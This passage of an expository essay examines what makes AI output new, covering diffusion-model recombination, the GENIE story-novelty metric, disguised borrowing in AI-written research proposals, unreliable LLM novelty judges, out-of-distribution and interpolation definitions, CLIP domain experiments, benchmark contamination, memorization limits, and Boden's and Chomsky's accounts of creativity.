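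Chen (2026), in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, describes another mechanism, in which neural networks tend to learn a smoothed version of the perfect denoiser. If the training data are the numbers −1 and +1, the perfect denoiser pushes every point to one or the other, while a smoothed one leaves some points in between. By this mechanism, generated pictures are blends of training examples rather than mosaics. The mathematics in the underlying paper, *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, mainly covers data that lie along a line.

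Text, unlike photographs, consists of discrete tokens. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the patch theory to images whose pixels take only a few separate values. Its formula weights each training patch by e^(−βd), where *d* is the number of pixels on which the patch differs from the current window and β grows as the noise disappears. For small color photographs with eight possible values per pixel, the formula and the network agreed on the most likely value 92 percent of the time with 3 × 3 windows, but only 82 percent with 7 × 7 windows. The theory still does not cover attention-based models, which include today's leading language models.

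### Is recombination enough?

Kamb and Ganguli call this mixing and matching of patches creative. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) judge mixing and matching in research much more harshly. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, their study of AI-written proposals, they count a method as plagiarism if it borrows a significant portion from two or three earlier papers without credit. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gupta and Pruthi object partly to the missing credit, and a combination can be new even if its sources should have been cited.

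The best argument for accepting recombination is that a ban on known parts would exclude nearly everything. Cantor's argument, for example, uses only lists, digits and changing a digit. The best argument against accepting it is that recombination can take very little effort. The 65,534 striped pictures are all new, but seeing one gives a good idea of the rest. A stricter view would accept a combination only if finding it took some insight into how the parts fit, as with Boden's analogies.

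Insight matters only to people who judge more than the product. Like Runco, the philosophers Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that something is creative only if the process that made it meets some condition. On their view, learning how a diffusion model works could change whether we call its pictures creative. Quanta Magazine (2025) presents Kamb and Ganguli's result as showing that the models' "so-called creativity" follows inevitably from their design. This alone doesn't count against the models, since a fixed procedure can still produce something nobody has seen. The three-legged trousers are a better reason for doubt, because they show that the process can fit small pieces together without making the whole coherent. In *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, May (2026) responded to Chen's account by saying "there's a bit more to it than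 that".

A test for novelty could also require a new rule, as in Boden's transformational form of creativity, but whether a work passes would depend on how finely one describes it. Schoenberg, for example, kept the twelve notes of the piano and changed how he organized them. Someone who counts notes as the parts can call his music a recombination, while someone who counts keys and cadences will call it a break with the rules.

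### Every output is old at some level

This difficulty affects every claim of structural novelty, not just claims about music. The argument runs as follows:

1. To compare the structure of two works, one has to describe them by some of their features and ignore the rest.
2. A vague enough description of any output also fits some earlier work.
3. Unless the output is a copy, a detailed enough description of it fits no earlier work.
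4. To call an output structurally new is to say that no earlier work fits its description.

It follows that every output short of a copy is new under one description and old under another. "Structurally new" has no definite meaning until the speaker fixes the level of description. The stanza about the tax audit shows how quickly the answer changes:

| Description of the stanza | Does earlier work fit it? |
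|---|---|
| A poem | Yes |
| Comic verse in galloping couplets about an official's visit | Almost certainly |
| The same, with an auditor, an offer of coffee and receipts in a shoe | Perhaps not |
| These exact words | Almost certainly not |

The paraphrase test rules out the last row, but it doesn't show which of the others to use, because the receipts in the shoe also survive a paraphrase. Counting new n-grams raises a similar problem, since the result depends on *n*, but a researcher can report the result for every *n*. Descriptions of structure can't be handled this way because they don't form a single scale. One description may keep the plot and drop the setting, while another does the reverse.

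A natural reply is that the ability claimed for a model determines the level at which to judge novelty. If the claim is that a network can apply known modifiers to a newly learned verb, then commands such as "jump twice" are new in the way that matters, and Lake and Baroni could check that they were. For the black and white pictures, the claim that the model can make images absent from its training data is true, but not the claim that it can make new colors, since every pixel copies a training pixel and none is ever gray. If someone credits a model with a new proof method, it is no objection that an older proof also argues by contradiction.

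The reply works less well for *West Side Story*. The claim that its authors invented a new plot concerns the events rather than the songs, but it doesn't settle whether Maria's survival is enough to make the plot new. Two critics could agree on everything that happens in both plays and still disagree about that. They would have to make the claim more specific before seeing the play, for instance by saying which changes to an ending count. Otherwise, either could pick the level that gives the answer they want. The bare claim that a model is "creative" doesn't fix a level at all, because it doesn't specify an ability.

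### GENIE: a score for each feature

One way to fix the level in advance is to write down the questions on which works may differ. *GENIE* (2026), by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and New York University, does this for short stories. The method has four steps:

1. **Features.** The researchers asked a language model ten times which features matter in creative writing, and grouped the replies. They ended up with six: characters (which they call "agent"), perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.
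2. **Questions.** For each writing prompt, a model generates questions that any story written for it might answer, without having seen the list of features. It then assigns each question to one feature.
3. **Dissimilarity.** Another model answers the questions for the new story and for every story in a stated comparison group, the population. It rates how similar each pair of answers is on a four-point scale. The novelty of the story on a question is the average dissimilarity between its answer and the population's answers.
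4. **Vector.** The average over all questions about a feature is the story's score for that feature. The researchers report the scores side by side and do not merge them into one number.

In symbols, the novelty of story *s* on question *q*, relative to a population of *N* stories, is

G(s, q) = (1/N) × Σₚ dissimilarity(answer of s, answer of p)

Suppose the population has three stories about a tax audit, and the four points on the scale correspond to dissimilarities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A new story is set in a lighthouse, unlike any of the others, so it scores 1 for place. It takes place in the present, like the others, so it scores 0 for time. Its setting score is the average of these, 0.5. The auditor's discovery matches two of the stories and differs from the third by 2/3, so the plot score is 0.22. The vector (0.5, 0.22) shows that the story is more unusual in its setting than in its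 plot, which a single average would hide.

The real population is 3,404 stories by 21 models. To test whether the scores respond to the right changes, the researchers took 100 other stories and had a model change one feature at a time while keeping the rest as constant as possible. They also had each story paraphrased three times. Changing a feature significantly raised its score for all six features. For every feature except characters and style, that score also moved more than any other. Paraphrasing barely changed the scores.

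The researchers ran the same test on older, single-number measures. The table shows some of the effects in standard deviations. Cosine distance compares numerical representations of whole texts, and the compression measure tests how much a file-compression program can shorten the stories by exploiting repetition.

| Measure | Plot changed | Setting changed | Only paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE, score for the changed feature | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
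| Cosine distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Compression | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |

The Creativity Index changed more in response to a paraphrase than to a new plot. Lu and colleagues designed it to measure wording, so this isn't a flaw in itself, but it means the index can't show that a story is new.

GENIE's scores have their own limits. Changing one feature of a story often changed others. One edit made a story's canned goods the narrator, for example, so the new version had to leave out whatever the cans could not witness. A bigger limit is that all 3,404 stories in the comparison population are by models, so a model that copied the plot of a little-known novel could get a high score for plot. Length can also distort the comparison. One prompting technique seemed to make stories more novel, but it produced texts of about 98 words, against a population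 average of 488. The researchers have so far tried the method only on fiction.

### Disguised borrowing in research proposals

Research ideas are usually compared with everything published on the topic, and a renamed method can be hard to recognize. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. Of these, 36 were new proposals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 14 were showcase examples from earlier projects on automated research. The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method corresponds one to one with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant portion was a mix from two or three papers.

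The experts gave a 4 or 5 to 36 percent of the 50 documents and considered only two completely original. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed the finding for 24 percent of the documents. They could not reach every author, so the true share may lie between the two percentages.

One showcase proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Its "resonance graph" is an earlier paper's weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly items are connected), and the other steps also match. The earlier paper's authors confirmed this. Experts in the original project had read the proposal without noticing the match, probably because they were asked to rate its novelty, not to look for a source.

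For this proposal, the claimed ability determines the level at which to judge novelty. The claim was that a model can devise new research methods, but once the original names are restored, no new method is left. The 14 percent of documents with a confirmed score of 5 fail the paraphrase test in this way. The 10 percent with a confirmed 4 are less clear, because they combine known methods and people dispute whether that is enough.

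The study does not show whether AI borrows more than people do, because the experts did not search human proposals with the same suspicion. They may also have been too severe because they were told to presume plagiarism. In four cases, researchers whose work was the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more.

Software did worse than the experts at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the match 89 percent of the time when it was given a disguised version and its source together, but only 51 percent of the time when it had to find the source with an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised versions it was given. Finding the right paper is harder than recognizing it because the new terms lead the search away from it.

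Even a close match in structure does not prove that the model copied. MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?* reports a 2026 finding by David Gifford and Zheng Dai that image generators can replicate an artist's style even when the training data contain none of that artist's work. Other artists' pictures evidently contain enough information about the style. A model might similarly arrive at a published method from related papers, in which case the method would not be new, but the model would not have plagiarized it.

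### Models as judges of novelty

Because experts are slow and expensive, many developers of automated research systems use a language model to judge which ideas are new. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They collected submissions to a leading machine-learning conference that reviewers had unanimously praised for originality. They paired these with either submissions that reviewers had called unoriginal or ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, and asked the judges to pick the more novel idea in each pair.

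Small changes to the judge's instructions had large effects. One version told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another left out that sentence and only asked which idea was novel. On pairs with an AI-written idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower without the sentence, and its verdict changed on 55.8 percent of pairs. The changed verdicts are a problem even if the reviewers were wrong about the ideas, since two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect indecision, because a tie counted as a wrong answer.

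The levels of description cannot explain this result, because the sentence about reviewers does not concern what counts as new. The judges are simply unreliable here. Sternlicht and colleagues also changed the standard itself by removing a warning against crediting trivial or incremental contributions. Every judge then did worse on pairs with an AI-written idea, while results for pairs of human ideas were mostly unaffected. They suggest that AI-written ideas may lean more toward such small additions.

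In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write assessments of novelty for 1,684 conference papers and compared them with what the reviewers had written. They reached a similarly negative conclusion, that the models have a limited understanding of scientific novelty.

Giving the judges related papers to read helped only some of them, and sometimes it only changed the level at which they described an idea. In one case, a judge working without any papers called an idea that joined two concepts novel, as the human reviewers had. After it received papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although none of those papers contained the combination. Both descriptions may well be accurate, and the judge's instructions did not say how much a new combination of known concepts should count.

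## New relative to the training distribution

A corpus search checks whether particular documents contain an output's words or ideas. When researchers call something out-of-distribution, they usually mean that it differs in kind from the training data, not just that no document contains it. But they do not all mean the same difference.

An item may be absent from the training set. It may be improbable under the training distribution. Or it may come from a domain, such as a language, a style or a subject, that the training data lacks. Every long sentence has a tiny probability, so "improbable" has to mean much less probable than typical text of the same length. The three properties often go together, but each can occur alone:

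| Item | Absent from the training set? | Improbable? | From a missing domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dentist left a wet umbrella beside the photocopier" | Almost certainly | No | No |
| A 40-digit software version code that one page in the corpus lists | No | Yes | No |
| The Swedish word "barn" (child), when the corpus is all English | No | No | Yes |

The umbrella sentence is new only because nobody happened to write it. The version code is in the corpus, and the web is full of such codes, but nobody could have predicted this one because it is one of about 10⁴⁸ possible strings of hexadecimal digits. The string "barn" is common in English, but it means "child" in Swedish, and a model that knew only English would think the word on a Swedish sign meant a farm building.

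Definitions in the research literature vary in the same way. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers reserve "out-of-distribution" for entirely new classes of object, while others include changes of style, context or domain. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a shift as any difference between the probability distributions of the training and test data. This definition compares whole datasets, so a shift can occur without any new kind of item. For example, a test set with 60 percent cats differs in distribution from a training set with 50 percent. Yu and colleagues also point out that no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so people can always argue about whether the resemblance behind an out-of-distribution success was too close for it to count as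 novel.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) uses photographs of varying brightness to illustrate the problem, since there is no natural point at which they leave the distribution. It suggests calling a set of images out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is clear, but it means that a model can never succeed on out-of-distribution images.

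### Is it "mere interpolation"?

Critics sometimes say that models merely interpolate between their training examples. Geometry can make this exact. An image with *d* pixel values is a point in a space with *d* dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the shape a rubber band would make around pins in a board, extended to any number of dimensions. A point *x* lies in the hull of the training points *xᵢ* if it is a weighted average of them:

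x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

For photographs, a point in the convex hull of the training data is a blend of training pictures laid over one another at different strengths. Under this definition, interpolation means handling points inside the hull, and extrapolation means handling points outside it.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue that by this definition models almost never interpolate. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each training example is a single random number. After 1,000 examples, a new number has a 99.8 percent chance of falling between the smallest and the largest. Now suppose each example is a list of 1,000 independent numbers. To lie in the hull, a new example must at least fall within the observed range for all 1,000 numbers, which has a probability of 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 percent.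 The hull is also much smaller than the box that these ranges form, so the true probability is far lower.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions *d* grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of *N* earlier ones tends to 1 if *N* is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is smaller. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and an image from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 150,528 dimensions.

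Real images are not random points in a ball, but new ones can fall outside the hull even if images vary in only a few underlying ways. For example, points on a circle differ only in their angle, yet a new point always lies outside the hull of the earlier ones, because the straight lines between those points run inside the circle. In tests on three image collections, Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they included more pixels.

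They found much the same inside a trained network, which represents each image as 512 numbers. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of ImageNet test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that these descriptions contain a simpler space. He used a second network to compress the activity of the last hidden layer into a few dimensions, and most test images lay in the hull in that compressed space. Better models needed fewer dimensions. He still agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that lying in the hull does not seem to be what matters for generalization.

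A critic who says that a model merely interpolates has to specify the space in which it does so. In pixel space, the claim is false even for the easiest test images, such as another photograph of a cat. It may be true in the network's compressed inner space, but the network had to learn that space, and arranging images of cats so that a new one falls among the old ones may be the hard part. Calling the model's behavior extrapolation doesn't help its defenders either, because in pixel space a bad classifier extrapolates as much as a good one. The claim is even vaguer for language, because sentences can't be averaged until someone converts them to numbers, and whether the model interpolates depends on how they are converted.

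### CLIP without drawings

Researchers can more easily test whether the training data lacks a domain, because they can remove the domain and train again. The best example concerns CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to match captions with pictures. It classifies a new picture by comparing it with a caption for each possible class and choosing the best match. Earlier image models, trained mostly on photographs, struggled with drawings of the same objects. CLIP did well on drawings, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalize to new domains.

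*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways in which the training data could explain CLIP's success. The data may contain the test images or near duplicates of them (sample contamination), or other images in the same style (domain contamination), such as a sketch of a dog when the test image is a sketch of a cat. Earlier work had removed near duplicates of the test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4 percent of the remaining training images, around 11 million, were renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like).

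Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the whole domain. They labeled 19,000 training images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, according to whether the picture kept fine textures or simplified them. With these labels they trained classifiers to sort a collection of about 200 million images. They kept an image only if a classifier was confident enough to be right about 98 percent of the time, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The standard tests turned out to mix the domains too, so they also made cleaned versions of those. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of equal size:

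| Training set (57 million images) | Natural images, standard tests | Renditions, standard tests | Natural images, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |

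CLIP trained without renditions scored 17.81 percent on cleaned rendition tests, less than half the 39.58 percent it scored when trained on a random sample. Accuracy on natural images hardly changed. Removing near duplicates alone had made little difference, so the lack of renditions in training must account for most of the gap.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalization to new domains. In their own results, though, CLIP learns something about drawings from photographs, since its accuracy of 17.81 percent is well above guessing among hundreds of classes. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

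The experiment covers one design of image-text model, one boundary between domains, and training sets of up to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger sets, because the gap was stable from 4 million images upward, and for other designs, because earlier studies found that the training data matter more than the design. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) adds that CLIP must train on a variety of domains before it can generalize to an unseen one. These findings don't show how well a language model would handle verse or legal writing if its training corpus contained none.

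### Words the model had already met

Language tests have a similar problem with individual words. Lake and Baroni could withhold "jump" from their networks because the networks had no other training text. A pretrained model was already trained on many sentences containing "jump" before it received its first SCAN command.

Psychologists avoid this problem with children by making up words. In the "wug" test, a child sees a picture of a creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and has to supply the plural. A child who says "wugs" has applied a rule, whereas a child who says "slugs" for a picture of two slugs might just be remembering the word.

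Researchers applied the same idea to COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some nouns appear in only one grammatical role in the training set and in a different role in the test. "Hedgehog", for example, is a subject in training but an object in test sentences such as "The cat saw the hedgehog". T5, a model that Google pretrained on web text, got about 83 percent of these test items right. When the researchers replaced the nouns with strings such as "bahufowu", which they could not find in T5's pretraining corpus, accuracy fell to between 64 and 69 percent. When they instead replaced each noun with a new token that had no pretraining, accuracy was between 6 and 32 percent.

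Pretraining clearly contributed to T5's original score, but not necessarily because T5 had seen "hedgehog" used as an object. Unfamiliar words might just be harder. In a control test that kept the made-up strings in the role they had in training, T5 got between 70 and 78 percent right, compared with 97 percent for real words. It did no worse on comparable items with the strings in a new role, scoring 74 to 80 percent. The loss with made-up strings therefore seems to come from the strange words and not from the new combinations. With brand-new tokens, however, T5 did much worse in the new role, scoring 37 percent in the best setup, compared with 79 percent in the old role.

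Pretraining can also lower a model's scores on brand-new tokens. A small T5 without pretraining scored 75 percent with them, while the fully pretrained version scored 28 percent. The drop of 14 to 19 points with made-up strings is therefore a safer estimate of how much the original score was inflated. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms that replacing the words sharply lowers the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining.

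### Test questions in other words

A whole test question can also be familiar without appearing in the corpus word for word. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that share a test item's task or logic but are worded differently. For example, one programming exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contain another function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

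Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 percent of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. They ranked training items by how similar their numerical representations were to those of the problems, then had a language model check the closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems, which are harder and come from a competition site. Standard decontamination methods, even in combination, removed only 11 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

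These figures use a broad definition of a duplicate, which includes any training item, even a more general exercise, if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. MBPP's exercises are also so basic that any large collection of code is likely to cover them. To measure whether duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems with no duplicates in the data they had searched. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on both halves, including the half that the model had not seen in any form.

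The gain on the unseen problems is more surprising. Neither those problems nor paraphrases of them were in the training data, yet training on other problems from the same benchmark helped as much as training on duplicates of the test problems themselves. The problems in a benchmark apparently resemble one another so closely that they form a small domain, which a model can learn. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test problems had almost no effect. Accuracy also didn't improve on related detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 did little better than chance on those, so they are a poor test of transfer.

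Among the other benchmarks, rewritten logic puzzles barely helped. But the gains with MBPP carried over to another programming benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55 to 67 percent, so some of what the model learned was more general.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP problem, so they mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR problems into ordinary training data, each at that rate. This raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in three models, though duplicates made up 5 percent of the data in total. They interpret their results as evidence that rising benchmark scores partly reflect contamination, not that progress is illusory. Training a model only on text from before a chosen year allows a stricter test, as long as the answers are newer than the text.

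### Degrees of novelty

Studies of how often a model has seen something suggest that novelty comes in degrees. The discussion so far has treated it as yes or no, depending on whether the training data contain an item or its domain.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test images whose objects never all appear together in CLIP's training data, although each object appears there separately. CLIP matched these images with their captions almost as well as it matched familiar combinations. Its success depended on how often it had seen each object, which Wiedemer and colleagues summarized with the geometric mean:

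f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If the training data contain one object a million times and another 100 times, the ordinary average is about 500,000 but the geometric mean is only 10,000. A single rare object therefore lowers the combination's geometric mean much more than its ordinary average.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing matters too. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

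PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Suppose "broom" and "pasta" each appear in one caption in a thousand. If they occurred independently, both would appear in one caption in a million. If they appear together in only one in ten million, the ratio of observed to expected frequency is 0.1, and the PMI, its natural log, is about −2.3. Rare pairs often consist of rare words, and PMI corrects for this.

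Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images of such pairs and had CLIP name one of the two objects. Accuracy rose almost linearly with PMI, with a correlation of 0.97, and was 14 points higher for the 5 percent of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest. Generated images of odd pairs might be hard to recognize for other reasons, so they also pasted small pictures of a second object into real photographs. Pasting in an object that seldom appears with the main one lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

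The two studies seem to disagree about whether an unfamiliar combination is harder than a familiar one, but they used different tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues mainly counted a match as correct if it was among CLIP's first ten choices, a lenient test. They also treated a picture of three objects as new if the three had never appeared together, even if each pair had. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues grouped captions by whether the model had seen all, some or none of their bindings, the links between an object and its attributes. In nine versions of CLIP, accuracy fell steadily from the first group to the third.

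Accuracy changes gradually with the amount of relevant training data, rather than dropping sharply between seen and unseen items. A pair that the model saw once is much more like a pair it never saw than like one it saw a million times. Lake and Baroni's networks also got better at new "jump" commands as their training included more composed examples. The amount of related evidence in the training data is therefore more informative than whether the item itself appears there.

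However, accuracy measures difficulty, which is not quite the same as novelty. A blurred photograph of a cat is hard to recognize without being new. Frequency effects are evidence for degrees of novelty only to the extent that researchers control for other causes of difficulty, as Qu and Xie tried to do.

### Can a model trained to minimize loss produce anything new?

Some people think that no measurement is needed, because the way models learn rules out novelty from the start. The argument runs as follows:

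1. Pretraining minimizes a model's loss on its corpus. The loss is lower the more probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next.
2. The model with the lowest possible loss on a corpus is one that reproduces the corpus exactly.
3. A trained model is therefore a store of its corpus, if an imperfect one.
4. A store can return only its contents.
5. So nothing that a trained model writes is new.

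The first two premises are roughly right. Kamb and Ganguli's theory of image generators starts from the same fact, that a perfect solution would return only training images. The third step fails because fitting a distribution is not the same as storing its samples.

A tiny model that predicts each word from the previous word alone shows the difference. Its training corpus has two sentences, "The auditor drank tea" and "A dentist drank coffee". To minimize its loss, it must begin with "The" half the time and follow "drank" with "tea" half the time. It then writes four sentences equally often, and two of them, "The auditor drank coffee" and "A dentist drank tea", are new. Minimizing loss therefore produces the new sentences here.

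Bechara and colleagues give the corresponding numbers for images. If each pixel can take eight values, there are 8¹⁰²⁴ possible 32 × 32 images but only 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible 3 × 3 patches. A training set can cover many of the patches but almost none of the images.

Large language models lack the room to store their training corpus, although their ability to take account of thousands of preceding words could in principle bring them closer to doing so. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 32 billion parameters could hold about 14 gigabytes. For a corpus of 4.2 trillion tokens, that is less than 0.03 bits per token, when even a yes-or-no answer takes one bit. This is an extrapolation, because the models they trained had at most 1.5 billion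 parameters, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the larger model to be able to store its corpus. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorize until they are full, then memorize less of the individual texts and begin to generalize.

A model that only stored its training text would also fail the usual check on training. Developers measure the loss on held-out text, and this model's loss there would be infinite because it would give no probability to anything outside its corpus. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimizing next-token loss can produce a model whose text is nearly indistinguishable from samples of the training distribution. A new sample from that distribution is usually a text that nobody has written before.

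Learning theory offers an even more direct counterexample to the general claim that examples can teach a learner only to repeat them. In "language generation in the limit", a learner sees valid examples from an unknown language, one at a time, and must eventually produce only new valid ones. According to *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), this is possible for every countable collection of languages, even if the learner's memory is limited. The result concerns idealized learners.

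Work on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, implies that a model that fits its distribution well must produce new statements. The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn from a corpus's source will not be in the corpus. A simple estimate of it is the share of items in the corpus that occur exactly once. If 200,000 facts in a sample of a million occur once, about 20 percent of future facts will be new. A guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts an estimate from a sample that large within about half a percentage point of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model whose probabilities match the source must give a similar share of its probability to statements absent from its training data.

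Most of the statements a model makes outside its training data may be false. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to such statements, and proves that innovation almost always brings hallucination if every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption because some scientific conjectures are more plausible than others. If a share γ of a model's plausible new statements is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every plausible falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5, and one per four falsehoods at γ = 0.2.

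Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The more facts occurred exactly once in the training data, the more often the models found correct answers dated after their training data ended. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate. They use "discovery" to mean that a model found an answer that it had not seen but other people already knew.

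A narrower version of the loss argument still holds. Next-token loss does not reward unseen sentences over familiar ones, or bold ideas over ordinary ones. Most of what a model writes will be like the umbrella sentence, absent from the training set but otherwise typical. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) similarly argues that next-token training favors "safe" continuations over conceptual leaps.

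Some models are repetitive. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that when six models were given a test of divergent thinking, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 percent of its answers on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families. This repetition may be due as much to post-training as to next-token loss, since training on people's preferences can also narrow a model's style.

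Even the narrower version applies only to what a model writes by default. An unusual prompt can make an otherwise very rare continuation probable, such as a sonnet in the vocabulary of tax law. And when developers later reward a model for correct proofs or working programs, the first premise no longer describes its training, because the model then learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from human text.

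## New relative to what a person has experienced

A person's reference set is everything they have read, heard and lived through. Nobody keeps a record of it, and it differs from a training corpus in content as well as size. An output can therefore be new to nearly every reader but present in the model's training data, or the other way round.

### New to its maker, new in history

Suppose a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden uses this example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* to distinguish two kinds of creativity. A surprising and valuable idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who comes up with it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. The child's remark is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare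 had the idea first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, because an idea nobody has had before is new to the person who has it.

Boden makes one exception. The girl would deserve less credit if an adult had encouraged her to speak figuratively and slipped some of the key ideas into the conversation. A user's prompt can likewise steer a model and supply some of the key ideas.

Franceschelli and Musolesi apply the distinction to language models. A text that is absent from the training set is new to the model, and they argue that it may well be new in history too, because models usually train on nearly all the text available. A person can much more easily have an idea that is new to them but not to history, since anyone can reinvent things that are in books they haven't read. Reinvention can therefore be evidence of a person's imagination, but it is much weaker evidence of a model's. The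 girl can show imagination by reinventing a line of Shakespeare, because her parents can confirm that she doesn't know the play. A model that makes the same comparison shows very little, since *Macbeth* is all over the web and nobody can tell whether the model could have thought of the comparison without it.

### What new sentences were meant to show

In ordinary speech, people often say things that are new to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* points out that its readers have probably never met the sentence they are reading, yet they understand it easily. The linguist Noam Chomsky calls this the "creative" aspect of language use, meaning that speech is unbounded and that stimuli do not control it. Unlike Boden, he does not require the sentences to be surprising or valuable, so "The bus was late because of the geese" qualifies.

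Chomsky, in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory*, draws a conclusion about the mind from this observation. His reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. Speakers can produce and understand new sentences without limit.
2. A finite list of remembered sentences would not be enough for that.
3. Speakers must therefore have internalized a system of rules, a generative grammar, that gives a form and a meaning to each of an unbounded set of sentences.
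4. These rules depend on structure that the surface of a sentence doesn't show, so a learner could not find them merely by cutting sentences up and sorting the pieces.
5. Learners therefore probably bring part of the system with them.

For the fourth step, Chomsky borrows an example from seventeenth-century French grammarians. They analyzed the sentence "Invisible God created the visible world" as three statements: God is invisible, God created the world, and the world is visible.

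The first two steps also apply to language models, but the third requires more than novelty. The toy model that produced "The auditor drank coffee" had only a table of which word follows which. Such a table soon produces errors in longer sentences, so the evidence for a grammar is that the long sentences are correct, not that they are new. Descartes, whom Chomsky cites as a predecessor, took speech as the best sign of another mind because it is not only new but also independent of stimuli and appropriate to the situation.

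Large models learn to write grammatical sentences from examples, which might seem to refute the last two steps. A defender of Chomsky can reply that children learn to do this from far less text.

### How much each has read

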